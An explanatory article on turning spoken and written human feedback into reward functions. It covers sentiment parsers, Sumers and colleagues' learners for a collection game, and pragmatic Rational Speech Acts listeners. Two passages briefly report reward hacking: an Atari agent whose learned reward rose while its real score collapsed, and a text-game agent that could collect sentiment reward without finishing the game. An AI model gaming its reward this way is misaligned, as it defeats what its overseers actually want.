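# Using language models instead of sentiment parsers to turn spoken and written feedback into rewards

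## What does it mean to learn a reward from what a person says?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what a person wants an artificial agent to do. The person reacts to the agent's behaviour, a program turns those reactions into numerical rewards, and the agent trains to maximise their total. The reactions may be button presses, choices between two recordings, or ordinary speech.

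*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the spoken case with a household cleaning robot. Engineers can program in advance how the robot plugs itself into an outlet, but not whether a particular owner wants it to charge in the living room or the kitchen. An owner who finds it in the wrong place might say, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", and the robot then has to work out from those words where to go in future.

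### Agents, rewards and weights

The robot is the agent. A state describes the robot's situation at one moment, including where it is, how full its battery is, and whether the owner is in the room. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as driving through a door. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, which here is one trip to recharge.

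A reward function gives a number to each state and action, which defines what the agent should pursue. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies this function, often as a game score, and the agent searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a high total reward. Nobody has written such a function for the owner's home, so the program has to learn an estimate of it, called the reward model.

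To make the estimate manageable, Sumers and colleagues describe each state and action by its features. A feature is a property such as "the robot is in the kitchen", with the value 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The reward is then a weighted sum:

R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, φ(s,a) is the list of ones and zeros, and w is a list with one weight for each feature. Suppose the owner's weights are −4 for being in the kitchen, +1 for being in the living room and +2 for charging. Charging in the kitchen earns −4 + 2 = −2, and charging in the living room earns 1 + 2 = 3. To score a whole trajectory, the program counts the steps in which each feature was present, multiplies each count by the feature's weight and adds the results. Anyone who knows w can rank every possible trajectory, including those the owner has never watched. In this setting, learning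 what the person wants therefore means estimating w.

A linear reward can express a preference only through weights on its existing features. Sumers and colleagues read the kitchen remark as a dislike of situations where the robot and the owner are both in the kitchen. Separate features for "robot in kitchen" and "owner in kitchen" cannot express a dislike that arises only when both are there, so the designer has to add a feature for the combination. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that addresses this problem by having language models use a person's corrections to add missing features, broaden features that are too specific and mask irrelevant ones.

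### What a button, a comparison and a sentence can carry

Most earlier work avoided language. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a trainer watch the agent and give feedback by pressing a button or saying "good" or "bad", which a program could map to a single number. Their system fitted a linear model to this feedback and chose the action it predicted the trainer would rate highest. In the video game Tetris, the agent cleared about 66 lines in its third game, while the self-taught programs in their comparison cleared five or none at that stage. Several of those programs reached far higher scores after a thousand games or more. Knox and Stone granted that advice in words is richer than approval or disapproval, but they judged it more burdensome to give and noted that the one natural-language interface they knew of needed manually labelled training samples.

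A trainer's rating can depend on how the learner behaved before, so treating it as a reward is sometimes a mistake. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog and rate each of its steps from −50 to 50. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route. Participants whose dog had previously behaved badly gave its first step an average of +9.8, while those whose dog had been mediocre all along gave the same step −18.3, so people were rating improvement. The researchers' algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's current policy. In a later variant, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), feedback is limited to −1, 0 and 1 and indicates only the direction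 in which to adjust the policy.

A preference comparison requires less of the person. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also say that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The reward model, a neural network with no hand-chosen features, assigns each clip a total reward. The researchers trained it to predict people's choices from the difference between the two totals, with a larger difference meaning a higher probability that people chose the higher-scoring clip. People typically took three to five seconds to answer, and the agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. Such comparisons later became a standard way of training chatbots.

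The information that each of these channels can convey is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* that a forced choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit. A button with three settings carries at most log₂3 bits, or about 1.6.

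These are upper limits, and the actual yield can be far lower. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a rater whose choice depends on the true difference in reward multiplied by the attention the rater gives to it. With no attention and no habitual preference for one side, the choice is a fair coin flip and carries no information about the reward, however large the true difference. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to establish which option is better. An even split of votes is therefore not enough to tell whether two options are equally good or the difference between them is hard to notice.

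If the robot's owner presses −1 at the end of the trip, the problem could have been the kitchen, the route, the noise or the hour. If the owner prefers a clip of the robot in the living room to one of it in the kitchen, any difference between the clips could explain the choice. But the remark about the kitchen identifies the feature and shows that its weight should be negative.

Yang and colleagues also draw an inference from the owner's choice of complaint. The owner could have complained about anything, so choosing this complaint suggests that the kitchen matters more than the alternatives. They therefore trained the reward model to score the change a user asked for above other changes the user could have asked for. In their study with people and a real robot arm, users rated learning from such remarks 23.9% higher than learning from comparisons, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient. Each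 remark in that study was about only one aspect of one movement, such as "move farther from the stove".

It is harder to set an upper limit on how much information a sentence can carry. For one simulated task, Yang and colleagues used a list of 629 sentences, and a choice from such a list could carry up to 9.3 bits. But a language model had produced most of them by rewording a small set of instructions, and choosing one paraphrase over another reveals nothing about the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly argues that people can convey a great deal per evaluation in language, but that recovering a reward from it is difficult because speech is imprecise and usage differs between cultures. How much a program learns from a sentence depends greatly on how well it interprets the sentence, while a button press needs almost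 no interpretation.

### Three forms of feedback

Sumers and colleagues sort what teachers say into three forms. Evaluative feedback judges what the agent did, as when the owner finds the robot charging in the living room and says "Great job". Imperative feedback specifies what the agent should have done, such as "You should have gone to the living room". Descriptive feedback states what is good or bad in general, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen".

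The form of a remark matters because it determines what the words refer to. Linking words to the states, actions or features they refer to is called grounding. "Great job" refers to the trajectory just completed, so the program still has to decide which parts of that trajectory the praise applies to, a problem called credit assignment. "You should have gone to the living room" refers to actions the robot never took, so the program has to identify those actions before it can learn from the remark. The kitchen remark refers directly to a feature.

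People use all three kinds of feedback. Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs play a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect objects and a teacher, who alone could see what the objects were worth, sent comments after each round. Evaluative comments appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved. Imperatives were probably rare partly because, in this game, spelling out the best route took more words than naming the valuable colours.

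Robotics researchers use different terms for many of the same ideas. In their survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) use "feedback" only for remarks about past actions and "guidance" for remarks about future ones, such as "Go to the living room" said before the robot sets off. Their "corrective feedback" tells the agent which action would have been right, so it corresponds to imperative feedback. Descriptive feedback has no exact counterpart. The closest is "general advice", whose meaning does not depend on when the person gives it, although they have in mind advice given before learning starts.

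The three forms do not cover everything a teacher might do. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked how they would help. The 204 answers fell into five groups. Evaluative feedback, corrective advice and information sharing roughly match the evaluative, imperative and descriptive forms. The other two were demonstration, which some participants gave by describing a whole movement in words, and deliberately holding back. Silence is hard to interpret as a reward. TAMER, for example, ignores it because the trainer may have left the agent to get on with the task.

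### Sentiment scores and language models

A sentiment score measures how positive or negative a text is. Among the comments Sumers and colleagues collected, "Keep it up excellent" scored +17, "Not a good move" −10 and "I think Yellow is bad" −16. The score does not identify what the speaker was positive or negative about. Aspect-based sentiment analysis identifies both the sentiment and its target. For a negative remark about a kitchen, it would produce a negative number and the feature "kitchen". The sentiment parsers that first turned free-form remarks into rewards combined a ready-made scorer with word lists and rules for finding the target.

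A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a prompt, it generates a continuation, called the completion, one small piece at a time. The prompt can hold almost any text, so a designer can include the owner's remark, a description of what the robot had just done, a list of features and a request for an answer in a fixed format, such as a weight for each feature. A program then reads the answer and passes it to the reward model. A language model used this way is a language-model interpreter. It needs no word list for kitchens, but the procedure does not guarantee that the completion matches what the owner meant.

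Language models can also be the agents being trained. The prompt then serves as the state and the completion as the action, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback. A chatbot user who types "that's not what I asked" has the same role as the robot's owner.

### The proposal to translate language into reward data

The idea of translating what people say into a form a reward model can learn from is older than the language models that now do it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed getting agents to do what users intend in two steps, first learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training a policy to maximise it. The paper listed natural language among the ways to make the first step practical. It argued that users could give feedback "much more efficiently"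 if a system could translate what they say into the "rigid format" that a reward model trains on.

Leike and colleagues hoped to save human effort. They observe that it is much easier to say "I would like you to make me coffee every morning at 8am" than to make the coffee oneself at that hour for several days while a machine watches. Similarly, one remark about the kitchen could lower the rating of every recorded trajectory that ends there, whereas a rater making comparisons would have to judge many pairs. They also hoped that reward models built around language would generalise more predictably to new situations and be easier for people to inspect, though they expected that making the models easier to inspect would need separate training.

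They also saw an obstacle, because a system has to learn how to interpret feedback from the feedback itself, which it cannot yet interpret. They suggested starting with established forms, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and widening the vocabulary step by step. A language model offers another way to start, since it has learned a good deal about what people mean by their words before the owner says anything to the robot.

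Researchers can test fairly directly whether such a model reads feedback more accurately than a sentiment parser, by comparing its output with what the speaker meant. That test doesn't show whether more accurate reading yields a reward closer to what the person values. Leike and colleagues warn that a reward model that captures most but not all of an objective can lead an agent to degenerate solutions, and they reproduce an Atari experiment in which the reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. The kitchen remark could lead to a less obvious failure. An interpreter might read it perfectly and give the kitchen a large negative weight, when the owner minded the robot only while cooking and would have been glad to have the floor cleaned at night.

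## How did sentiment parsers turn feedback into rewards?

Sentiment analysis usually measures whether people like a film, a book or a product. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) used it in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* to help an agent learn the video game Mario Bros. from spoken explanations. Their program classified each sentence as advice, such as "Jump on enemies", or a warning, such as "Do not fall into chasms".

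### Advice and warnings in a Mario game

The classifier was a neural network that other researchers had trained on sentences from film reviews. It scored each sentence as a whole, whereas many earlier methods scored each word separately and added up the scores. Krening and colleagues treated positive and neutral sentences as advice and negative sentences as warnings.

A sentence that named an object and an action could then guide the agent. "Jump on enemies" gave jumping a very high artificial starting value whenever an enemy was near, while a warning gave the action a very low one. After the agent had tried the advice a set number of times in a particular situation, it dropped the artificial value and relied on the rewards it had earned there. Sentiment influenced what the agent tried first, but the reward function still came from the game. This limited the damage from mistakes, and an agent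 given deliberately bad advice about chasms soon did as well as one given no advice.

Five people played the game and then explained it aloud, at first in any way they liked. The classifier handled about 86% of the positive and neutral sentences correctly, but only 47% of the sentences it labelled negative were warnings. The researchers then asked the same people to recommend one action for each object. Only 4 of their 44 sentences were warnings, but the classifier labelled more than half of the 44 negative, and 84% of those labels were wrong.

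Krening and colleagues called these errors false negatives, meaning advice that the classifier mistook for a warning. Some arose because people gave reasons for their advice. "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it" is good advice, but it mentions shooting and avoidance. Others arose because the advice named something that sounds unpleasant, as in "There are holes in the ground you should jump over". Mario's world is full of enemies, fireballs and chasms, and film reviewers use these words differently.

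To fix these errors, the researchers split each negative sentence into clauses and scored them separately. If at least half of the clauses were positive or neutral, the sentence counted as advice. The sentence about the shell just met this threshold because its first clause was neutral and its second was negative. This rule raised accuracy from 56% to 83% for the free explanations and from 50% to 86% for the prompted ones, or roughly 85% overall. But it could also turn a real warning with a neutral opening, such as "When you reach the wall, don't jump", into advice to jump.

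The 85% figure measures only how well the classifier sorted sentences. The study did not cover matching free-form speech to objects and actions, so Krening and colleagues trained their agents on a survey in which the same five people chose actions from a list. With the best of this advice, Mario fell into chasms about 16% of the time after 400 rounds of learning, compared with 34% without advice. That result supports using human advice, but none of the advice had passed through the sentiment classifier.

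Krening and Feigh (2018) did connect the classifier to a learning agent in *Newtonian Action Advice*. They had 24 people train two agents in a rescue game. One agent learned from spoken reactions such as "Good job" and "You're wasting time", which the classifier sorted into positive and negative. The other followed four spoken words: "up", "down", "left" and "right". Participants found the second agent less frustrating and more intelligent, and trained it in less time. The agents also used different methods to learn from what people said, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the sentiment step.

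### Sentiment as an extra reward

Deshpande and Fleisig (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, made sentiment part of the reward itself. They worked with text adventures, in which the player types commands and reads descriptions of what happens. These games often award points only after many steps, but the descriptions contain hints along the way. A passage about broken ankles, for example, suggests that jumping into the river was a mistake. The researchers calculated the agent's reward as:

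total reward = game reward + 0.1 × sentiment

The sentiment score ran from −1 to 1, and the better-performing version ignored scores between −0.7 and 0.7 as too uncertain. The multiplier had to be small because, with larger values, an agent could collect so much reward from cheerful descriptions that it no longer needed to finish the game.

Results depended heavily on the sentiment classifier. In a set of cooking games, the agent's best score without sentiment was 3.0. Adding sentiment from BERT, an early language model that takes each word's context into account, raised the score to 4.1 when the researchers trained BERT on film reviews and to 5.0 when they trained it on winning and losing runs of the games. A simpler classifier, trained on the same film reviews but limited to individual words, lowered the score to 0.3.

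When Deshpande and Fleisig removed the games' points for intermediate steps, no version scored above 0.3. Sentiment could improve on the designers' reward function but not replace it.

The learner that Sumers and colleagues built had no such reward, so it had to estimate the whole reward function from a teacher's remarks.

### Scoring the words

In their game, each level had 20 objects, five in each corner, with values between −10 and 10. An object's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its shape determined the size of that value. The learner had eight seconds per round, enough to reach one corner and collect some or all of the objects there. The teacher then typed as many messages as they liked.

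The program first split every message at exclamation marks, full stops, commas and semicolons, and treated each piece as a separate remark, because teachers often combined several forms of feedback. For example, "Good job, but yellow is bad" contains both praise for the last round and a general description.

VADER, a free program for analysing social media posts, then gave each piece a sentiment score. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built it around a list of about 7,500 words, abbreviations, slang terms and emoticons. Ten people rated each entry from −4 to 4, and the program uses the average, which is 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible".

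Five rules adjust these values. Exclamation marks, capital letters and words such as "extremely" strengthen the sentiment, while words such as "marginally" weaken it. If a sentence contains "but", the part after it counts more than the part before. A negation in the three words before a sentiment word reverses that word's sentiment. Splitting messages at commas interferes with the rule about "but" because it often separates the two parts of the sentence.

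VADER adds up the adjusted values and converts the total x into a number between −1 and 1. In the version distributed with NLTK, a Python library for processing text, the formula is:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

For a remark whose only sentiment word is "good", the formula gives 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15) = 0.44. Sumers and colleagues multiplied the result by 30 to bring its range closer to that of the object values, so "good" contributes about 13. The same calculation gives the −10 they report for "Not a good move". NLTK multiplies a negated word's score by −0.74, so 1.9 becomes about −1.4, and applying the formula and the factor of 30 gives −10.2.

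VADER is accurate at the task it was designed for, which is rating how positive or negative a text is. When Hutto and Gilbert had it sort tweets into positive, neutral and negative, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while individual human raters scored 0.84. The correct answer for each tweet was based on the average opinion of 20 raters about how positive it was. The test didn't measure whether VADER could identify a teacher's opinion of yellow objects.

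### Finding what the remark is about

To find the target, the program first classified each remark as evaluative, imperative or descriptive. Sumers and colleagues hand-labelled 685 remarks from pilot experiments and trained a simple statistical classifier on the single words and word pairs in them. It scored 0.86 on F1, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every label is correct.

The remark's form determined how the program filled in f, a list with one number for each feature. The numbers recorded which features the remark was about and in what proportion.

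For evaluative feedback such as "Good job", the program counted the features of the objects the learner had just collected, so the feedback applied to everything picked up in that round.

Every imperative remark in this game referred to a group of objects, as in "Top left would have been better". The researchers wrote regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, to find mentions of the four corners. The program then counted the features of the objects in the named corner, including any the teacher would have wanted the learner to skip.

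For descriptive feedback, additional regular expressions searched for the names of colours and shapes. Teachers might call the same colour "pink", "magenta", "purple" or "violet", so the researchers listed these words as synonyms. They had deliberately chosen colours and shapes that are easy to name.

The program then scaled f so that its entries added up to 1, which gave a remark about five objects the same total weight as a remark about one. The scaling also made the program treat the sentiment score as the average value of those objects. Praise with a score of 17 therefore implied an average of about 17, although no object was worth more than 10. Inflating every weight by the same factor leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged, but an enthusiastic remark can still outweigh a calm one about a better object.

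### Updating the weights

Given a sentiment score and its target, the program had to work out the teacher's weights w. Sumers and colleagues used Bayesian linear regression, a method that starts with a range of plausible weights and narrows it with each observation. They assumed that the sentiment score ζ follows a normal distribution:

ζ ~ N(f·w, σ²)

In other words, the score should equal the average weight of the features in question, apart from some random noise with variance σ². Before the first remark, each weight had a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10. The researchers set σ² to ½ after trying a range of values. For the first remark, the updated mean of feature k is then:

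wₖ = 25 × fₖ × ζ / (25 × (f·f) + ½)

"The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment score of 13 and refers to one feature, so fₖ = 1. The new mean for light-blue squares is 25 × 13 / 25.5, or about 12.7. The variance falls from 25 to about 0.5, so a single remark removes most of the uncertainty. The estimate can still be wrong. If a later remark about light-blue squares scored −10, the mean would fall to about 1.5, close to the average of the two scores. The regression cannot detect that one of the remarks was a joke or that VADER misjudged it.

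Praise for a whole trajectory is harder to use. Suppose the learner collects five objects, of which three are of one kind, one is of a second kind and one is of a third kind that the teacher dislikes. The teacher is pleased overall and says something with a score of 17. Here f = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and f·f = 0.44, so the denominator is 25 × 0.44 + ½ = 11.5. The three means become:

- first kind: 25 × 0.6 × 17 / 11.5 ≈ 22.2
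- second kind: 25 × 0.2 × 17 / 11.5 ≈ 7.4
- third kind: 25 × 0.2 × 17 / 11.5 ≈ 7.4

The bad object has received the same credit as the harmless one. This is the credit assignment problem, and the regression can solve it only with more evidence. If the teacher adds that the third kind of object is bad, with a score of −16, the mean for that kind drops from 7.4 to about −15.5. The other two means rise to about 28.7 and 9.6, because the bad object cannot explain the earlier praise and the regression attributes more of it to the other objects.

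To choose its next trajectory, the program drew a random set of weights from its current estimates and picked the best of 124 possible collections of objects under those weights. Because the draw was random, the program sometimes tried objects whose value was still uncertain.

### Two rules for what teachers leave unsaid

Sumers and colleagues call the system described so far the "literal" learner. It had trouble with remarks that contain no sentiment words. A teacher who typed only "pink circles" almost always meant that pink circles were good, but VADER scored the remark 0, so the literal learner estimated with high confidence that pink circles were worth nothing.

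A second version, the "pragmatic" learner, added two hand-written rules based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to stay relevant and say no more than they need to. The researchers chose simple rules over fuller models of how listeners reason about a speaker's intentions.

One rule replaced a neutral score with 15. "Pink circles" then gave a mean of about 14.7. The other rule was based on the assumption that teachers mention what matters. After each update, the program made a second one with a score of −30 for all the features the first had not covered, so the weights of unmentioned features gradually fell.

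The second rule suits a remark like "get the pink squares", which implies that the other objects are less useful. It makes less sense after criticism of a whole trajectory. "Not a good move" would lower the weights of both the objects that the learner had collected and those it had left behind, even though one of the objects left behind might have been the better choice.

### A network trained from start to finish

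Sumers and colleagues also built a learner without a sentiment scorer, word lists or rules for grounding. This small neural network took the teacher's message and the features of the collected objects as input and estimated nine reward weights. The researchers compare this approach to training a cleaning robot at the factory so that it can later adapt to its owner.

The training data came from the 104 pairs of people who had played the game. Most of their rounds had gone well, which could have biased the network towards positive predictions, so the researchers used equal numbers of rounds with positive and negative scores. This left 388 rounds from 98 teachers. They rewrote each round for all 36 possible assignments of colours and shapes to values, changing the words in the message to match, so a remark about good pink squares could also become one about good blue circles. They tested the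 network on teachers and reward functions that were not in the training data.

The network represented a message as the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Averaging discards word order, so "pink is good and yellow is bad" and "yellow is good and pink is bad" had the same representation. The network still learned to treat the forms of feedback differently. It linked praise and criticism to the objects that the learner had collected, and the names of colours and shapes directly to those features.

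It failed on negative descriptions, which were rare in the training data. The household owner's "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is a negative description.

Training also required knowing each teacher's true reward function. The researchers knew it because they had assigned it, which they could not do for a real household.

### How well the learners did

To test the three systems, Sumers and colleagues recruited another 148 people and had each of them teach one learner for ten rounds. They scored each round as a percentage of the highest possible result. They also tested the learners on recorded messages from the earlier games between people. The scores, averaged over the ten rounds, appear in Sumers and colleagues:

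| Learner | Teachers in live test | Live score | Score with recorded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 46 | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Neural network | 55 | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Pragmatic | 47 | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Human | 104 | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic learner, which used the two hand-written rules, scored an estimated 7.8 points higher than the literal learner across the live and recorded tests combined (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The researchers found no reliable difference between the network and the literal learner.

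The pragmatic learner came within 1.5 points of the human average, but the comparison is rough. Human learners saw their score after every round, so they had information about the rewards that the programs lacked. However, some of them ignored their teachers, and the researchers kept those games in the average. The human pairs also came from a different recruitment website than the teachers in the live test.

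All three programs scored higher with a live teacher than with recorded messages. The researchers found no statistically significant difference overall, but they did find that programs with a live teacher improved faster over the ten rounds. A live teacher can respond to what the learner has just done, while the recorded messages were responses to another learner's mistakes.

In another test, the researchers drew messages at random from many teachers and measured how well each learner then played 100 new levels. With only descriptive remarks, the literal learner scored 40.6 and the pragmatic learner 58.2. With only imperative remarks, they scored 16.7 and 31.7. Teachers often name something in a description or command without saying that it is good, so the rule for neutral remarks probably accounts for part of the gain.

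The network did better than the literal learner when it could learn from many teachers, but the two performed equally well with individual teachers. Sumers and colleagues suggest that one person's unusual way of writing hurt the network's performance more. The single-teacher result is more relevant to a household robot, which has to learn from the people in its home.

### What a new task would require

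Much of the parser worked only for this game. VADER and the regression could be reused unchanged for another task, but the researchers had written the features, the colour and shape synonyms and the patterns for corners by hand. They had also labelled the 685 pilot remarks and chosen the numbers 30, 15, −30 and ½ for this setting.

For the cleaning robot, a designer would have to list new features, such as rooms, times of day and who is present, along with synonyms for each. The labelled remarks might also need replacing, since people probably talk to a robot in their kitchen differently from how they type to a partner in a game.

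Imperative feedback would be the hardest part to rebuild. Four search patterns can find "top left" on a square map, but "You should have gone round the other side" describes a route that depends on the furniture and the robot's starting point. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that linking such language to actions in complex settings is an open research problem.

The neural network did not use the word lists, but it would need a new set of messages with known rewards for every new task. Where suitable recordings exist, researchers still train small models to estimate how people respond. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) trained reward models on recorded conversations between children and caregivers. Each model uses what the child says to predict how favourable the caregiver's reply will be on one of four measures. Those predictions are the rewards for a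 language model that learns to speak like a child.

Sumers and colleagues suggested giving the sentiment parser a more complete model of what the teacher is thinking. For the network, they suggested "stronger language models", by which they meant recurrent networks, which process words in order, or word vectors that another program had already learned from a large body of text. These would have given the network knowledge of English that it could not learn from 388 rounds of a game, though it would still have needed examples in which somebody knew the teacher's true rewards. Sumers and colleagues also thought that combining the two approaches might work best.

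## What must be inferred beyond the tone of the words?

The sentiment parser Sumers and colleagues built in 2020 assumes that the warmth of a remark matches the value of what it refers to. People break this assumption in consistent ways, and the owner of the cleaning robot could do so several times in one evening.

### Where sentiment and reward come apart

"Charge in the living room" implies approval but scores 0, just as "pink circles" did. The parser's rule for neutral remarks corrects this case by replacing the 0 with 15.

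The same rule makes sarcasm worse. Suppose the owner finds the robot in the wrong place and says, "Great, the kitchen again." The parser splits the sentence at the comma. "Great" scores about 19 and counts as praise for the trip that just ended in the kitchen. "The kitchen again" scores 0, which becomes 15 in the kitchen's favour. Both halves raise the kitchen's weight, although the owner wants it lower. Enthusiasm can also mislead without sarcasm. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an enthusiastic "Wonderful" that expresses reluctant acceptance.

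A person might sincerely say, "The start is good, but the end is bad." The parser gives the two halves of the sentence opposite scores, but it applies every evaluative remark to the whole trajectory. Both scores therefore affect the same features and partly cancel, and the program loses the information about which part of the trajectory to change.

Politeness also weakens the link between tone and value. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a model of polite speech in which a person giving feedback balances informing the listener, being kind, and making a good impression. "Good effort, though the hallway might be nicer" may be a complaint, and much of its warmth comes from the speaker's wish to be kind and make a good impression.

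Anger can also be unrelated to the agent. If the owner comes home and says "What a horrible day" while the robot is charging in the living room, the remark scores about −16. A classifier that treated it as evaluative feedback would attribute the negative score to the living room.

"That beeping is horrible" also scores −16, while "Stay off the stairs" scores 0, even though a fall down the stairs would probably be far worse for the owner than a beep. A reward weight represents how much of one thing a person would give up for another, and the intensity of a word is weak evidence of that.

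### A speaker who chooses words and a listener who works backwards

A human listener handles most of these remarks by pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker means from why they chose those words in that situation. A framework from cognitive science called Rational Speech Acts turns this into mathematics. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set it out in three steps:

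L₀(w | u) ∝ ℒ(u, w)

S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β × U(u, w))

L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

Here u is the utterance and w is what the listener wants to know, such as the owner's reward weights. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need scaling to make the probabilities add up to 1.

The literal listener, L₀, uses only the conventional meanings of words. ℒ(u, w) is 1 if the utterance u is true of w and 0 if it is false. The speaker, S₁, considers every available utterance and tends to choose one with high utility U, which measures its effect on the literal listener. A larger β makes the speaker choose the best utterance more reliably. The pragmatic listener, L₁, applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability that the speaker would say u if w were true by P(w), the probability of w before anyone spoke.

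Suppose the owner says, "Some of the rooms are fine." This is true whether the owner accepts only some rooms or all of them, so the literal listener, L₀, gives each possibility a probability of ½. "All of the rooms are fine" is true only in the second case. If the utility is the logarithm of the probability L₀ gives the truth, and β is 1, an owner who accepts all rooms says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. An owner who accepts only some rooms always says "some". Bayes' rule gives 1 / (1 + ⅓), so the pragmatic listener is 75% sure that at least one room is off limits. With β = 3, the figure is 90%.

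The listener gets the extra information from what the owner could have said but did not. This inference is only as accurate as the listener's model of the speaker. An owner who says "some" out of habit would mislead this listener, and the simple version cannot handle sarcasm because its modeled speaker never says anything literally false. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) notes that researchers have extended the framework to hyperbole and politeness by giving the modeled speaker other aims.

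### Advice for one choice or for many

Sumers and Hawkins's team changed the speaker's aim to suit reward learning. Their speaker chooses words to help the listener earn high rewards. The best words then depend on how many decisions the listener will make without further help, a number the team calls the horizon, H.

Their example is a guide advising tourists who pick mushrooms. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and red and solid make no difference. Each patch offers three mushrooms, and a tourist picks one. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, and a description gives the value of one feature. The utility of an utterance is:

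U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the reward the tourist can expect in the visible patch, and U_future is the average over all possible patches.

Consider a patch with a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2. "Pick the spotted red one" earns 1 there. In a random later patch it earns only 0.25 on average, because two-thirds of patches have no spotted red mushroom and the tourist then picks at random. "Green is worth 2" is no help in the first patch, where a random pick earns −0.67 on average. But about three-quarters of all patches contain something green, so it earns about 1.28 in a later one. The formula gives these utilities:

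| Patches visited (H) | "Pick the spotted red one" | "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Instructions suit an agent that will act once under supervision, while descriptions are better for one that will act alone for longer. In simulations covering all 84 possible patches, speakers who could use either form switched entirely to descriptions as the horizon grew.

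A listener can run this reasoning backwards. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking about the present choice, so the listener should generalise cautiously. A description suggests a longer horizon and supports broader conclusions. Since the listener rarely knows H, it can consider every plausible value and add up the results:

L₁(w | u, s) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

When someone tells a robot "Go to the living room," they might mean only that there are guests in the kitchen tonight, while "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" applies to future evenings too.

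To test the theory, the researchers had 99 online participants each advise 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 utterances. Each tourist would visit the visible patch and zero, one or three unknown ones. Participants chose an instruction or a description from menus and never learned how the tourists fared. Of the 99 participants, 96 used both forms. They favoured instructions for tourists who would visit only the visible patch and descriptions for the rest.

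The researchers then measured how much reward different listeners would earn in new patches after a single utterance. Random picking would earn 0 on average, and perfect knowledge would earn 1.75. The literal listener earned 0.79. The pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.94, slightly more than one that knew the true horizon (0.93), perhaps because participants did not follow the theory exactly. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91.

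The advice also helped agents that went on to learn by trial and error. Over 25 picks, an agent with no advice scored 12.14 points less than it would have by always choosing the best mushroom. The shortfall was 10.23 points for an agent that read the advice literally and 9.55 for one that inferred the horizon.

One prediction was that a speaker who cares only about the tourist's reward would exaggerate, saying a spot is worth 2 when it is worth 1, so that the tourist is sure to pick it. Participants regularly chose the true value instead. But they were choosing numbers from a menu, where exaggerating means saying something plainly false, while someone who calls a beep "horrible" can exaggerate without doing that.

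### What the choice of words adds to the choice of flight

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) works with free text. In its example, a customer tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also expensive. Naming the airline suggests that it matters to the customer, but leaves their attitude to price open. A program that looks only at which flight the customer wants might conclude that they like expensive flights.

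Their speaker model mixes two motives:

S₁(u | w, s) = α × P_action(u | w, s) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | w)

P_action is the probability of the utterance if the speaker only wants the listener to pick the best flight in the current set, s. To calculate it, the model finds the flight that the weights w favour and determines which phrases would lead a listener to select it. P_reward is the probability of the utterance if the speaker is describing their preferences in general. The researchers set α to 0.5, which gives the two motives equal weight, then used Bayes' rule to infer w from the utterance.

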